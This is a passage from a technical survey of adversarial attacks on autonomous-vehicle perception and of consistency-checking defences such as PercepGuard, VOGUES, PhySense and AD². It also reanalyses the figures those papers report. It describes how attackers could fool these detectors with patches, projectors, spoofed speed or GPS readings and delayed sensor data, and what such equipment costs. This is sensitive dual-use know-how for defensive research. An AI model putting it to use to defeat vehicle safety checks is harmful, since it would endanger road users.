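The simulated attack seems reasonably strong. Man and colleagues hardly penalised large changes to the pixels, and they set the weight on each goal at a level above which they saw little further improvement. But they tested only one pair of classes, car and person, which have very different outlines. An attacker who wanted a cyclist to pass as a pedestrian would have less to change. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on tracking drones covered in a later section, also builds consistency over space and time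 into the search.

### How far the boxes have to change

In one BDD video, the camera vehicle follows another car at about 30 mph, and the car ahead stays near the centre of the picture. The defence-aware patch made that car's box tall and narrow without moving it, and PercepGuard accepted the label "person" because the boxes alone don't show whether the camera vehicle is moving.

Turning causes a similar confusion. When the camera vehicle turns at a junction, a person standing on the pavement moves across the picture, much as a crossing car does when the camera vehicle is waiting at a red light.

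To measure how much the boxes must change, Man and colleagues altered the box coordinates directly instead of the image. They took 181 sequences of ten boxes and searched for the smallest change that gave the attacker's class. In over 87% of the sequences, the altered boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. Halving the width of a car's box gives an IoU of 0.5, and so does shifting it sideways by a third of its width. Smaller changes were enough in the remaining sequences, fewer than 13% of the total. Slight jitter therefore isn't enough to fool the network in most cases, although the search shows only that smaller changes are hard to find and doesn't rule them out.

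Training in the simulator weakened the network here too. On BDD, the simulator-trained network detected 87% of defence-aware attacks with the smallest patches, compared with 98.7% after training on real video.

### Adding the vehicle's own speed

The second version of PercepGuard adds vehicle data to its input. For every frame, it receives four numbers for the object's box, three for the camera vehicle's velocity, and three for the object's velocity relative to that vehicle. The network learns which combinations of these ten numbers go with which class from clean examples rather than hand-written rules.

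BDD doesn't provide all of this data, so Man and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, where a speed sensor measures the vehicle's own velocity and LiDAR measures the relative velocity. They added random noise to both velocities to imitate sensor errors. All the attackers knew the defence and used 60 × 60 patches, and some could also falsify the readings of one or both of these sensors.

| Sensors under attack | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
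|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

In the first row, the 86% comes from BDD without vehicle data and the 99% from CARLA with it. Man and colleagues present this as an improvement, but they give no result for defence-aware attacks on CARLA without vehicle data, so some of the gain may come from the change of dataset. For example, CARLA has three broad classes, while the BDD test had five.

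A comparison within the table gives better evidence that speed data helps. With the same simulator and patch size, detection fell by 14 points when the attacker could falsify the speed sensor's readings, so the network must have been relying on them.

The paper's abstract has a similar problem. It gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99% against defence-aware attackers, as if one system had achieved both. The 5% is for BDD, but the 99% is for CARLA, where vehicle data brought detection to that level and the false alarm rate was 8%. One version achieved roughly both figures against the smallest patches on BDD, but those are the easiest attacks to detect, and that version used no vehicle data.

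### Why own speed matters more than relative speed

Falsifying the LiDAR data lowered PercepGuard's score by less than two points, although relative velocity and the camera vehicle's own velocity each supply three of the ten numbers. Man and colleagues explain that the boxes already show relative speed, because an object's box grows as it gets closer. The boxes don't show the vehicle's own speed in this way.

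For motion straight ahead, an object's speed over the road is

$$v_{\text{object}} = v_{\text{own}} + v_{\text{relative}}$$

where $v_{\text{relative}}$ is positive if the object is pulling away. Suppose the camera vehicle follows a car at 30 mph and stays 20 metres behind it. The relative speed is zero, so the object must be moving at 30 mph, which no pedestrian can do. Making the box tall and narrow doesn't change that.

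An attacker who can falsify only the LiDAR would have to report a relative speed of about −27 mph to bring the sum down to walking pace. At that speed, the gap would shrink from 20 metres to about 10 in the 0.8 seconds that five CARLA frames cover, and the box should nearly double in height. If the attacker can't make the box grow that much, its height contradicts the false reading.

If the attacker can falsify the speed sensor instead, a reading of 3 mph is enough. The relative speed is still zero and the box still doesn't grow, as expected when a person walks ahead of a slow car. The network doesn't calculate this sum explicitly, but the detection rates suggest that it learned something similar.

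When all three sensors were under attack, the detection rate was 72.7%, lower than the 85.7% on BDD without any vehicle data. Man and colleagues attribute this to larger networks generally being easier to fool. A simpler explanation is that extra inputs help the defence only while the attacker can't control them, and here the attacker can set six of the ten inputs directly and needs the patch only for the other four.

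### An attacker who can change half the picture

The patches above are confined to the target car. Man and colleagues also simulated a projector powerful enough to change more than half of the pixels, covering everything in view except the sky.

On BDD, without vehicle data, the detection rate fell to 42.4%. The misclassification rate was 88.1%, hardly higher than with the largest patch, because pixels away from the car have little effect on its label. But changing those pixels let the attacker move and reshape the box much more freely. On CARLA, where the network also had genuine velocities, it detected 96.9% of the attacks. This comparison again mixes two datasets, but the 55-point gap is probably too large for that alone to explain.

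The success rates reported for this test don't match the paper's formula. The formula gives about 51% for BDD, from 0.881 × (1 − 0.424), and about 2.8% for CARLA, but the paper reports 62.7% and 1.9%. Even by the corrected figure, about half of the attacks on BDD succeeded. So without vehicle data, PercepGuard depends heavily on the attacker being unable to change much beyond the car itself.

### What such an attack would cost

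Man and colleagues argue that few attackers could afford the equipment. In their road tests, a 40-inch monitor five metres away filled about 20 × 20 pixels, so a 60 × 60 patch would need a 120-inch monitor. They found outdoor displays of 50, 55 and 75 inches for about $3,200, $3,800 and $10,000, and estimate that a 120-inch display would cost $40,000. They call the price trend exponential, but an exponential curve through those three prices would put the 120-inch display at roughly $80,000.

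The size of the screen may be a bigger obstacle than its price. A widescreen 120-inch display is about 2.7 metres wide, much wider than a car. The 40-inch monitor would also reach 60 × 60 pixels, because a screen fills more of the picture from closer up, but only at about 1.7 metres. Vehicles get that close mainly in slow traffic, where a needless stop does little harm.

For projectors, they use a rule of thumb:

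$$\text{lumens needed} \propto \text{strength of the pattern} \times \text{ambient light} \times \text{distance}^2$$

The researchers used a 300-lumen projector that cost $180. At night, from two metres away, its pattern had a tenth of the strength typically needed to evade PercepGuard. For an attack from three metres, the rule gives 300 × 10 × (3/2)², or 6,750 lumens. The researchers name a 9,000-lumen model that costs $13,000.

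For daylight, they suggest a used 75,000-lumen projector that costs $375,000. But they put daylight at 40,000 lux and the night scene at 30, so by their rule a daylight attack would need about 9 million lumens. No one is likely to mount this attack in daylight at any price, which is a stronger conclusion than theirs.

Both estimates assume that the attacker needs a device that can change its pattern from frame to frame. A printed pattern is far cheaper, and it can also create apparent movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles. In one example, as the angle changed, the vehicle's detected position drifted by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres towards the path of the car behind the camera, and that car braked hard.

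This attack falsifies the vehicle's path but not its class, so it avoids the conflict between the attacker's two aims. PercepGuard has already proved weak against a similar attack, which placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car (*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*). Neither attack shows that a print could also maintain a false label and a person-shaped box over several frames. But an attacker can produce consistent false motion for less than the price of a large display.

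### Falsifying several sensors at once

Judging by the table for CARLA, the speed sensor is the one to protect. Man and colleagues consider it hard to attack because the attacker's equipment has to be within a few centimetres of the vehicle. They add that anyone attacking several sensors would need to understand each system and synchronise the attacks precisely.

The distance is a real obstacle, at least for an attacker in another car, but the sensor offers little protection. The common type counts magnetic pulses from a ring that turns with the wheel. In *Automotive Security Virtual Exploration Platform for Wheel Speed Sensor Attacks*, Vo, Yedla Ravi and colleagues (2025) note that it can't distinguish false pulses from true ones. They built a small tabletop model that lets students see how false pulses change the measured speed.

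The synchronisation argument looks weaker because speed changes slowly relative to the camera's frame rate. If the speed reading stays near walking pace for a few seconds, it will fit the label "person" in every frame, no matter exactly when the patch starts to work.

A single attack can also affect several sensors. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024; abstract in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*) designed a cheap object that affects all three types of sensor in a driving system simultaneously. Two small objects of this kind continuously hid a vehicle from a real test car. This removal attack targeted outward-facing sensors, so it doesn't show that an attacker could falsify the car's own speed in the same way.

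An attacker can also falsify the measured relative speed by radio. In simulations, *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) caused a radar to report that the vehicle ahead was braking hard, with false distances and speeds that agreed with each other and with the laws of physics. A check that uses only radar data would find no inconsistency. PercepGuard would still have the camera's bounding boxes, and its performance fell only slightly when the attacker controlled the relative speed.

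A better argument for leaving speed-sensor attacks out of the threat model is that an attacker who can falsify a car's speed readings has little need to make the car detect a pedestrian who isn't there. In a simulation in *Mitigation of Sensor-Level Cyber-Physical Attacks on Electric Vehicle Powertrains* (2026), false speed readings made an electric car reach about 70 km/h, 41% above its set speed of 50 km/h.

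In Man and colleagues' road tests, however, the speed came from the dashboard camera's GPS receiver, not the wheels. A system could compare GPS with the car's motion sensors, but *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (2025) presents an attack that can defeat this check by predicting the vehicle's motion and sending GPS values to match.

For speed, though, that attack stays close to the true value to avoid suspicion. Fooling PercepGuard would require a much larger error, such as a reading of 3 mph when the car is doing 30. A check like SAVIOR, which compares a vehicle's sensor readings with the motion its commands should produce, should easily catch such a large, sudden change.

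### Genuine data that arrives late

Vehicle data can also mislead when every measurement is correct. Systems that combine sensors have to match readings taken at the same moment, and an attacker inside the vehicle's network may be able to delay some of them. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested such delays on four object detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. They assumed that cryptography protected the content of every message.

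The effect depended on how the system combined its sensor data. CLOCs processes each sensor's data separately and merges the results at the end, while VirConv-L combines the raw data at the start. With a LiDAR delay of 200 milliseconds, the shortest the data allowed, the share of vehicles correctly found in an urban scene fell from 84% to 20% for CLOCs, but only from 83% to 76% for VirConv-L.

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues found similar effects and extended the tests to tracking. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard tracking score for cars by 73%. When they delayed camera and LiDAR equally by five frames, the score fell by only 1.4%, so most of the drop came from the mismatch between the sensors rather than the delay itself. In a driving simulator, old LiDAR data made a vehicle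 collide with an oncoming truck it had failed to detect, and brake for another vehicle that had already passed.

They criticise PercepGuard for not checking when its data was recorded, and conclude that it can't detect old LiDAR scans if the resulting tracks still look plausible. This follows from PercepGuard's design, but they didn't run PercepGuard to confirm it. They also didn't test their attack on a real car. The attack requires access to the internal network, which Man and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have.

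Neither team delayed the speed readings that matter most to PercepGuard, but short delays would probably have little effect. If a car accelerates at 2 metres per second per second, a reading that is 200 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.4 metres per second, or about 1 mph. At that acceleration, a reading would have to be about six seconds old to make a car travelling at 30 mph appear to move at walking pace. If the car's speed is constant, even a long delay causes no error. Old readings with new timestamps are a greater risk, because one taken while the car was stationary would show a speed of zero.

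Shahriar and colleagues tested a learned check that detects delays by measuring how well recent camera and LiDAR data match. Its AUC was 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant, and 0.92 and 0.88 when it varied at random. They also recommend signed timestamps and comparisons with the vehicle's motion sensors.

### Making the inputs harder to predict

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) proposes that a sensor test its surroundings by periodically sending out a known signal and comparing the response with the one it expects. A mismatch reveals that an attacker is supplying a false signal. The method applies to wheel-speed sensors and would protect the speed reading before PercepGuard uses it.

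Man and colleagues suggest randomising recording conditions such as the camera's direction, focal length or the vehicle's speed. A defence-aware attacker has to know in advance what boxes a person would produce, and unpredictable changes would make that harder. They didn't test the idea, and it conflicts with their assumption that the camera's position and direction are fixed. Changing the focal length also changes the size and apparent movement of every box, so the network would have to learn each class's normal behaviour at every setting or receive the current setting as an input, which would then need the same protection as the speed reading.

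## Adding body parts, relations and appearance to the motion check

PercepGuard raises no alarm when a hijacked track still moves like a car's. Muller and colleagues confirmed this on BDD driving videos by shifting the tracks of cars 200 pixels to the left or right. Neither PercepGuard nor SCEME, which checks scene context, detected any of these attacks.

Several designs from 2024 to 2026 therefore also use the picture to check an object's parts, surface texture, size in metres or effect on the traffic around it. This gives an attacker more to falsify, but most of the evidence comes from the same camera and passes through networks that an attacker can also try to fool.

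### Matching parts to tracks

VOGUES, the defence that Muller and colleagues built after their own hijacking attack, relies on the fact that visible objects have visible parts. A car has wheels, bumpers and a roof, and a person has a head, a torso and limbs. VOGUES finds them by pose estimation, a technique that marks key points such as elbows or wheels in a picture. It runs alongside the object detector and the tracker:

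1. **Isolate.** A network cuts each object out of the frame. Vehicles and pedestrians have separate networks, because pedestrians are often far away or in crowds.
2. **Find the parts.** Another network marks the key points, up to 20 for a vehicle, and the program groups them into one set per object.
3. **Draw a box.** The program draws the smallest upright box that contains each set.
4. **Match.** For each class separately, it tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set of parts. The two boxes in a pair must have an IoU of at least 0.5. If no complete pairing exists, the program raises an alarm.
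5. **Check the movement.** If the pairing succeeds, an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that PercepGuard also uses, predicts the next set of parts from the earlier ones. The program raises an alarm if the real set differs too much from the prediction.

An attack that hijacks a track leaves an empty box in one place and the object's parts, with no box around them, in another. An attack that removes the object's box leaves only the parts. If an attack relabels a car as a "person", the car's parts and the "person" box are in the same place but can't be paired because they belong to different classes.

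The IoU requirement matters when an attacker stretches a box. Suppose the attacker widens a parked car's box from 100 to 250 pixels, so that the car seems to block the lane. The car's parts are all still inside the box, so the box would pass a test that required only this. But the IoU is 100/250 = 0.4, too low for a match.

Smaller changes pass the check, such as stretching a box to 190 pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.53, or shifting it sideways by up to a third of its width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, the largest such shift is 0.6 metres, which is less than the 0.9 metres that can make a car ahead seem to be off a local road. For a car 4.5 metres long, seen from the side, it is 1.5 metres. The digital hijacking tests moved every track by 200 pixels, so they don't show how VOGUES handles shifts near this limit.

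Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES can't detect creation attacks. They modelled it on human perception, and false objects can look real to people too. A projected pedestrian has a head, a torso and limbs, so the matching rule pairs its box with another. The rule should still flag a false box that contains no picture of an object, but they report no test of this.

A projected pedestrian doesn't help a hijacker much. If the hijacker moves a real pedestrian's track onto the projected one, the track contains body parts again, but the real pedestrian's body parts are left without a box.

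Another way to check the boxes is to outline each object pixel by pixel. Muller and colleagues decided against this because most networks that do it ran at fewer than 10 frames per second. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the object detector's boxes with outlines from a second network, and needs no additional training.

### How often VOGUES is right

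Against pipeline-aware attackers, VOGUES detected 99.49% of digital attacks on pedestrians and 100% of those on vehicles. The rates were the same for all four kinds of attack tested: hijacking, misclassification, removing one object, and making the tracker lose everything. Muller and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't affect pose estimation.

A simpler reason may be that the digital attacks changed the output directly, since the paper describes them as moving tracks, deleting boxes and swapping classes. The pose network would then have received the same picture each time and couldn't have produced different results. The pedestrian tests also used 19,562 images rather than videos, so the movement check presumably had nothing to compare.

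The physical tests are smaller but more informative. The team used a projector for hijacking and a 40-inch monitor for misclassification, on quiet roads and at the entrance to a building. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Attack | Target | Successful attacks | Detected by VOGUES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Vehicles | 33 | 30 |
| Hijacking | Pedestrians | 16 | 16 |
| Misclassification | Vehicles | 36 | 33 |
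| Misclassification | Pedestrians | 16 | 16 |

In total, VOGUES detected 95 of 101 attacks, or 94%. The attacks it missed typically involved distant vehicles in the dark, whose wheels and bumpers are hard to make out.

The false alarm rate was 1.78% on 1,600 driving samples and 2.98% on 1,442 pedestrian images. Muller and colleagues give an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be right because it is higher than both. Weighting the two rates by sample size gives 2.35%.

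If each driving sample is a full 40-second BDD clip, VOGUES would raise about one false alarm every 37 minutes, compared with an estimated six a minute for PercepGuard on a busy street. That rate seems almost too low for such a strict matching rule, which should trigger an alarm on any frame where one network finds a pedestrian and the other doesn't. The samples may therefore be much shorter than whole clips.

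The rate also depends on the setting. On 782 sports images it rose to 20.2%, partly because the object detector often put one box around a blurred crowd where the pose network found several people. A later section covers an outside test of VOGUES on tracking drones.

### Size, texture, behaviour and relations in one score

PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), combines four kinds of evidence. It detects only misclassification, but it also proposes the correct class.

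The program begins by converting the scene to three dimensions. A network estimates a 3D box for every object from the camera images alone, and the program calculates speed and acceleration from the positions of these boxes. With $f_r$ for the frame rate and $c_t$ for an object's position along one axis in frame $t$, the acceleration is

$$a_t = f_r^2\,(c_t - 2c_{t-1} + c_{t-2})$$

Working in metres removes a weakness of PercepGuard, which can't easily distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away, but it makes the check sensitive to errors in the estimated positions. At five frames per second, an error of 10 centimetres in the middle of three consecutive positions changes the calculated acceleration by 25 × 0.2 = 5 metres per second per second, about as much as hard braking.

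From this 3D scene and the picture, the program collects its evidence:

- **Size.** It looks up how often objects of each class in a dataset have the measured length, width and height, and converts these counts into class probabilities.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions inside the box and classifies their patterns of light and dark. A patch covers only part of an object, so some samples should still show metal or cloth.
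- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network identifies behaviours such as "vehicle turning left" from the object's positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes. Hand-written rules then rule out behaviours that are physically impossible for the measured motion.
- **Relations.** Other hand-written rules look for objects that react to each other. If an attack makes the object detector label a car a "person", the driver behind still follows it like a car.

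PhySense is therefore partly model-based and partly learned. Few existing datasets had behaviour labels, so three people helped build a set of 13,857 labelled examples, which Yu and colleagues released.

A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a statistical model for choosing the labels of several connected items together instead of one at a time. Here the items are the objects in the scene, and the program links any two that interact. In slightly simplified form, the score that *PhySense* gives to a set of labels $y$ is

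$$S(y) = \sum_k \Big[\sum_f p(y_k \mid f) + w_1(y_k)\sum_{b \in B(y_k)} p_b(k)\Big] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j)$$

In the first part, $p(y_k \mid f)$ is the probability of label $y_k$ for object $k$ given its size or texture. $B(y_k)$ is the set of behaviours that belong to that label, and $p_b(k)$ is the probability that the object is showing behaviour $b$. The last sum covers all linked pairs. Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ so that the true labels score at least as high as any others. The program then looks for the labels with the highest score.

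Suppose a patch makes the object detector label a car a "person" while another car follows close behind. With the following car's label fixed as "car", and with invented numbers, the terms for the attacked car might be:

| Evidence | Score for "car" | Score for "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Texture | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Behaviour | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Relation to the car behind | 0.5 | 0.2 |
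| Total | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The patch has changed the result for texture, but the overall result is still clearly "car". Because that differs from the object detector's label, the program raises an alarm and suggests "car" instead.

In practice, the following car's label isn't fixed, and the relation term depends on both labels. Ten objects with five possible classes each can be labeled in almost ten million ways, too many to try one by one, so the program uses belief propagation, which passes information along the links between objects. It also keeps an object's earlier label if that label has been consistent over recent frames and still matches the object detector's output, which leaves more time for new and disputed objects.

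### Which evidence matters most

The main tests used 53,829 short sequences from nuScenes, KITTI and the CARLA simulator, and about 62% of them contained a successful attack. The attacks were simulated, using patches and projected patterns on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. PhySense detected at least 99.6% of the misclassifications in every test and gave the correct class for at least 98.1%. The false alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and CARLA and zero on KITTI. Most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which matter little for driving.

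PhySense's reported miss rate on nuScenes with large patches, 5.43%, is inconsistent with the other reported figures. The miss rate should count only attacked objects with a wrong class, but PhySense gave the correct class for 98.34% of attacked objects, so at most 1.66% can have kept a wrong one.

The team also removed each kind of evidence in turn and trained the rest again:

| Evidence used | Attacked objects given the correct class |
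|---|---|
| All four | 98.3% |
| Without relations | 88.6% |
| Without texture | 87.0% |
| Without behaviour | 83.3% |
| Without size | 70.2% |

Size matters most in PhySense, and checking it requires no comparison between frames. A patch can make the object detector misclassify a car, but the car is still four metres long. Behaviour matters second most, so movement over time helps a good deal but isn't the main reason PhySense works.

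For the road tests, Yu and colleagues recorded 8.6 hours of video with a Tesla Model 3. The target vehicles carried printed patches or screens, or had patterns projected onto them. The screens and the projector often failed in daylight, so the team tested them in the evening and indoors. The team reports results similar to those on the datasets, but slightly worse when other road users blocked the view.

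PhySense takes 37 milliseconds on average, and the texture step is the slowest. In a simulated drive, the delay changed the car's path by less than three centimetres.

### Comparing looks and motion as probabilities

PhySense evaluates each kind of evidence separately and adds up the results at the end. In January 2026, *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* presented a network that combines appearance and motion much earlier.

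The network has two streams. The appearance stream reuses the features the object detector has computed inside each box, which saves time. The motion stream receives nine numbers per frame: the object's position on the ground (two numbers), its size (three), its velocity (two) and its acceleration (two).

The motion stream passes these nine numbers through two groups of sine and cosine functions. The slowly varying functions respond mainly to large differences, such as that between walking pace and motorway speed, while the rapidly varying ones also respond to small differences. Both groups process one frame at a time, so they can't themselves separate slow movements from fast ones, and the paper is speaking loosely when it describes them as capturing "inertial trends" and "jitter" respectively. Their information about jitter comes mainly from the velocity and acceleration, which depend on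 neighbouring frames.

Each group then retrieves the appearance features that best match its view of the motion. For a genuine object, the two sets of features should be similar. If they differ, the network uses the difference to adjust the appearance features, and it repeats the process over three layers.

At the end, the network produces one set of class probabilities from appearance, $P$, and another from motion, $Q$. It compares them with a symmetric divergence, a measure of disagreement that doesn't depend on which set comes first:

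$$E = \sum_y \big(P(y) - Q(y)\big)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $E$ is above 0.2, the program raises an alarm and replaces the class based on appearance with the one based on motion.

Take two classes, "car" and "person". If appearance gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and motion gives 0.6 and 0.4, then $E$ is 0.1 × ln(0.7/0.6) − 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.04. If motion gives 0.3 and 0.7 instead, $E$ is 0.68, well above the threshold. Two further cases show how the measure differs from PercepGuard's simple comparison of the most likely classes:

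| Appearance (car, person) | Motion (car, person) | $E$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.61 | Yes |

In the third row, the most likely class is "person" by appearance and "car" by motion, but both are so uncertain that there is no alarm and the label stays "person". An attacker can therefore escape detection by making the object ambiguous. In the last row, the most likely class is "car" by both, but their confidence differs enough to raise an alarm. This false alarm does no harm, because the replacement class is also "car".

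Training pushes $E$ towards zero on clean examples and above 0.9 on attacked ones. The network therefore needs attacked examples to train on, whereas PercepGuard learned from clean tracks only. All the training attacks used one patch method, but the tests also included a second patch method and projected light.

On test videos, $E$ stayed around 0.05 for clean objects and rose to between 0.6 and 0.9 under an ordinary patch attack. When a car braked sharply without any attack, $E$ briefly reached or slightly exceeded the threshold. A driving system might therefore do better to wait for several high values in a row before reporting an attack, although this would add a short delay.

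### Replacing the label

When the same team ran both systems on nuScenes, the trajectory–appearance network gave the correct class for 92.1% of attacked objects, compared with 86.5% for PhySense. *PhySense* reports about 98% on nuScenes, apparently for the same 21,763 sequences. The new comparison used different patches and a different detector, YOLOv8 instead of YOLOv3, so the set-up may affect accuracy by more than the 5.6 points between the two systems. The network had its largest reported lead on small projected patterns, where it corrected 83.5% of attacked objects and PhySense corrected 72.8%. All of these attacks were simulated.

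It was also faster, at 19 milliseconds against 42, helped by reusing the object detector's features.

The team also attached the trained network to two other object detectors without retraining it, and it still corrected more than 71% of the labels. This would let a manufacturer change its detector and keep the defence. But the features inside different detectors vary in size and meaning, and it isn't clear how a network fitted to YOLOv8's features could use those of another detector.

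Automatic correction could also let an attacker change an object's label by distorting only its track. If a car's false motion looked enough like a pedestrian's, $E$ would rise and the program would replace the correct label "car" with "person". Man and colleagues recommended only warning the planning software, which avoids this problem. PhySense is less exposed because its label also depends on size and texture. The 2026 tests don't cover this risk because the attacker in them has no control over tracking.

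### When the attacker knows about the extra evidence

To evade VOGUES, an attacker who knows about the defence has to move or hide the object's parts as well as its bounding box. Muller and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the image that does this to both. The attack always succeeds if the change can be any size, so they measured how large the change had to be instead of how often the attack succeeded.

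The paper's abstract gives the noise needed as "30× stronger" than in earlier attacks, but the main text gives it as 49.9% stronger. None of the paper's tables contains either comparison. In the detailed results, the average pixel changed by 127.27 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a spread of 8.43. As shares of the full scale, these numbers are 49.9% and 3.3%, exactly the values the paper gives for the increase. So 49.9% is almost certainly the size of the change itself rather than an increase over earlier attacks.

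An increase of 49.9% would also make little sense, because the ordinary attack would then have to change the average pixel by 85 levels, a third of the full range, and Muller and colleagues call its noise almost imperceptible. A factor of 30 would put the ordinary attack at about four levels, which fits that description, but they give no measurement that confirms it. The reliable figure is 49.9% of the full range, a change that anyone looking at the scene would notice.

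The movement check accounts for more than half of this. Without it, the corresponding figure was only 21.9%. The attacker could then pull the parts into any shape inside the false box, such as a person with stretched limbs and missing joints.

A conspicuous attack can still succeed if nobody is watching. In 40 simulated videos, Muller and colleagues allowed changes only on surfaces that a projector could reach, but set no limit on the projector's brightness. VOGUES detected 10% of the attacks, another 5% failed to achieve their goal, and the remaining 85% succeeded.

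In the physical tests, by contrast, VOGUES detected every defence-aware attack that fooled the tracker or the object detector. The attacker was limited mainly by the projector, which at two metres at night reached a tenth of the strength the attack needed. By the paper's rule of thumb, a projector ten times as bright would be enough at that distance. If the team's projector resembled the 300-lumen model in the PercepGuard tests, that means about 3,000 lumens, and the PhySense team used a 4,000-lumen projector on the road. The perfect score is therefore due at least as much to the weak projector as to the defence.

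Muller and colleagues also cite a theorem that a combination of models is more reliable than the object detector alone if the models are right often enough. They state that VOGUES meets this condition, but with two extra models, the margin in their formula can't exceed 0.5. The theorem requires a margin of about 1.75 for an object detector that is right 90% of the time, so the case for VOGUES has to rest on the experiments.

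Attackers usually use gradients to improve a patch, but they can't calculate gradients through some of PhySense's steps. *PhySense* therefore tests the defence with a genetic algorithm, which creates many patches, keeps the best and combines them. When the attacker tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour evidence, 12.0% of the patches evaded PhySense in at least one sequence. When the attacker used only the final outputs as a guide, 7.0% did. Attempts to exploit the labels carried over from earlier frames all failed.

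These rates are low, but the search was slow, and the team expects the attack guided by final outputs to improve with more time. The more targeted attack also left out size, the evidence whose removal hurt PhySense most. An attacker might do better by aiming at the network that estimates the 3D boxes, because size, behaviour and relations all depend on it. That network has gradients, so an attacker wouldn't need a genetic algorithm to fool it.

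The trajectory–appearance network faced a stronger attacker in one respect, who knew all its weights and could calculate gradients through it:

| What the attacker tries to do | Labels corrected on nuScenes |
|---|---|
| Fool the object detector only | 92.1% |
| Also smooth the track | 78.6% |
| Also suppress the response to jitter | 72.5% |
| Also make appearance and motion agree on the false class | 72.4% |

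Under the strongest attack, the miss rate rose to 16.9%. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* explains that the attack is difficult because a pattern strong enough to change the class tends to make the boxes jitter, and smoothing the boxes weakens the pattern. In the paper's plotted example, $E$ hovered around 0.2 instead of returning to 0.05. That put it right at the attack detector's threshold, so small changes in the pattern or the scene could decide whether the detector raised an alarm.

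The 72.4% figure is optimistic because the attacker had no control over the tracking software. A patch can affect tracks without access to the tracker. Jia and colleagues hijacked tracks by changing only the boxes that the tracker received, and an attacker who did the same here could falsify the motion that the network uses to correct the label.

### Driving systems without boxes or labels

All of these defences need the output of an object detector, and most also need tracks. End-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, may provide neither. *AD²*, published in February 2026, describes an attack detector for such systems that uses only the camera images.

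The team first measured how much harm attacks on the cameras can do. It ran two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a route of 1,130 metres in the CARLA simulator. The attacks imitated three methods:

- sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture
- electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips
- faint digital noise that creates "ghost" objects

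The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. With blur in every eleventh frame, Transfuser finished the route but hit two vehicles, which gives a score of 100 × 0.6² = 36. With blur in every frame, its score fell to 0.13.

The results for interference and ghost objects were less consistent. Interfuser scored 100 in some runs with interference but 74 without any attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The scores appear to come from single runs, so only the large differences are informative.

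The attack detector, also called AD², takes the images from three cameras at two moments, 0.05 seconds apart:

1. A small image network turns each picture into 64 numbers.
2. A transformer, a type of network that relates every item in its input to all the others, compares the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap.
3. A second transformer compares the two moments.
4. A final layer chooses one of four labels: clean, blur, ghost objects or interference.

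The team trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of moments from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. AD² labelled every test pair correctly. CyberDet, an earlier attack detector with about 20 times as many parameters, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per decision, and CyberDet took 0.26.

However, the test provides little evidence about consistency over time, because the correct label depended only on the later moment. A pair with an attacked image followed by a clean one counted as clean, although the two didn't match, and a pair with the same attack at both moments counted as attacked. Comparing the two moments can't produce a perfect score under these rules, so the network must have learned to recognise blur, coloured strips and the ghost-object noise in the images themselves.

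Recognising known attacks is useful, but the result may not carry over to others. AD² was trained and tested on the same three attack methods and has no label for anything else, such as a patch on the car ahead. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. With no errors in 1,780 clean pairs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 decisions per second.

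The team didn't test AD² against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attack would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves, which background noise would disturb. That is plausible for blur and interference, but not for ghost objects, because an attacker who can already edit the digital image can also adjust the noise they add to avoid AD².

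## Tests by outside researchers on tracking drones

Most of the detection rates reported for PercepGuard and VOGUES come from the teams that built them or from teams promoting a rival defence. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, September 2025) tested both, and a third defence called VisionGuard, on drones that follow a person. The team had no stake in any of these defences, but it wasn't neutral, because it wanted to show that an attack it had designed could evade them.

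The drones use a tracker that follows one chosen person, like those Muller and colleagues hijacked with a projector. The drone steers to keep the tracker's box around the person in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that shrinks the box, so the drone flies close enough to catch or knock down.

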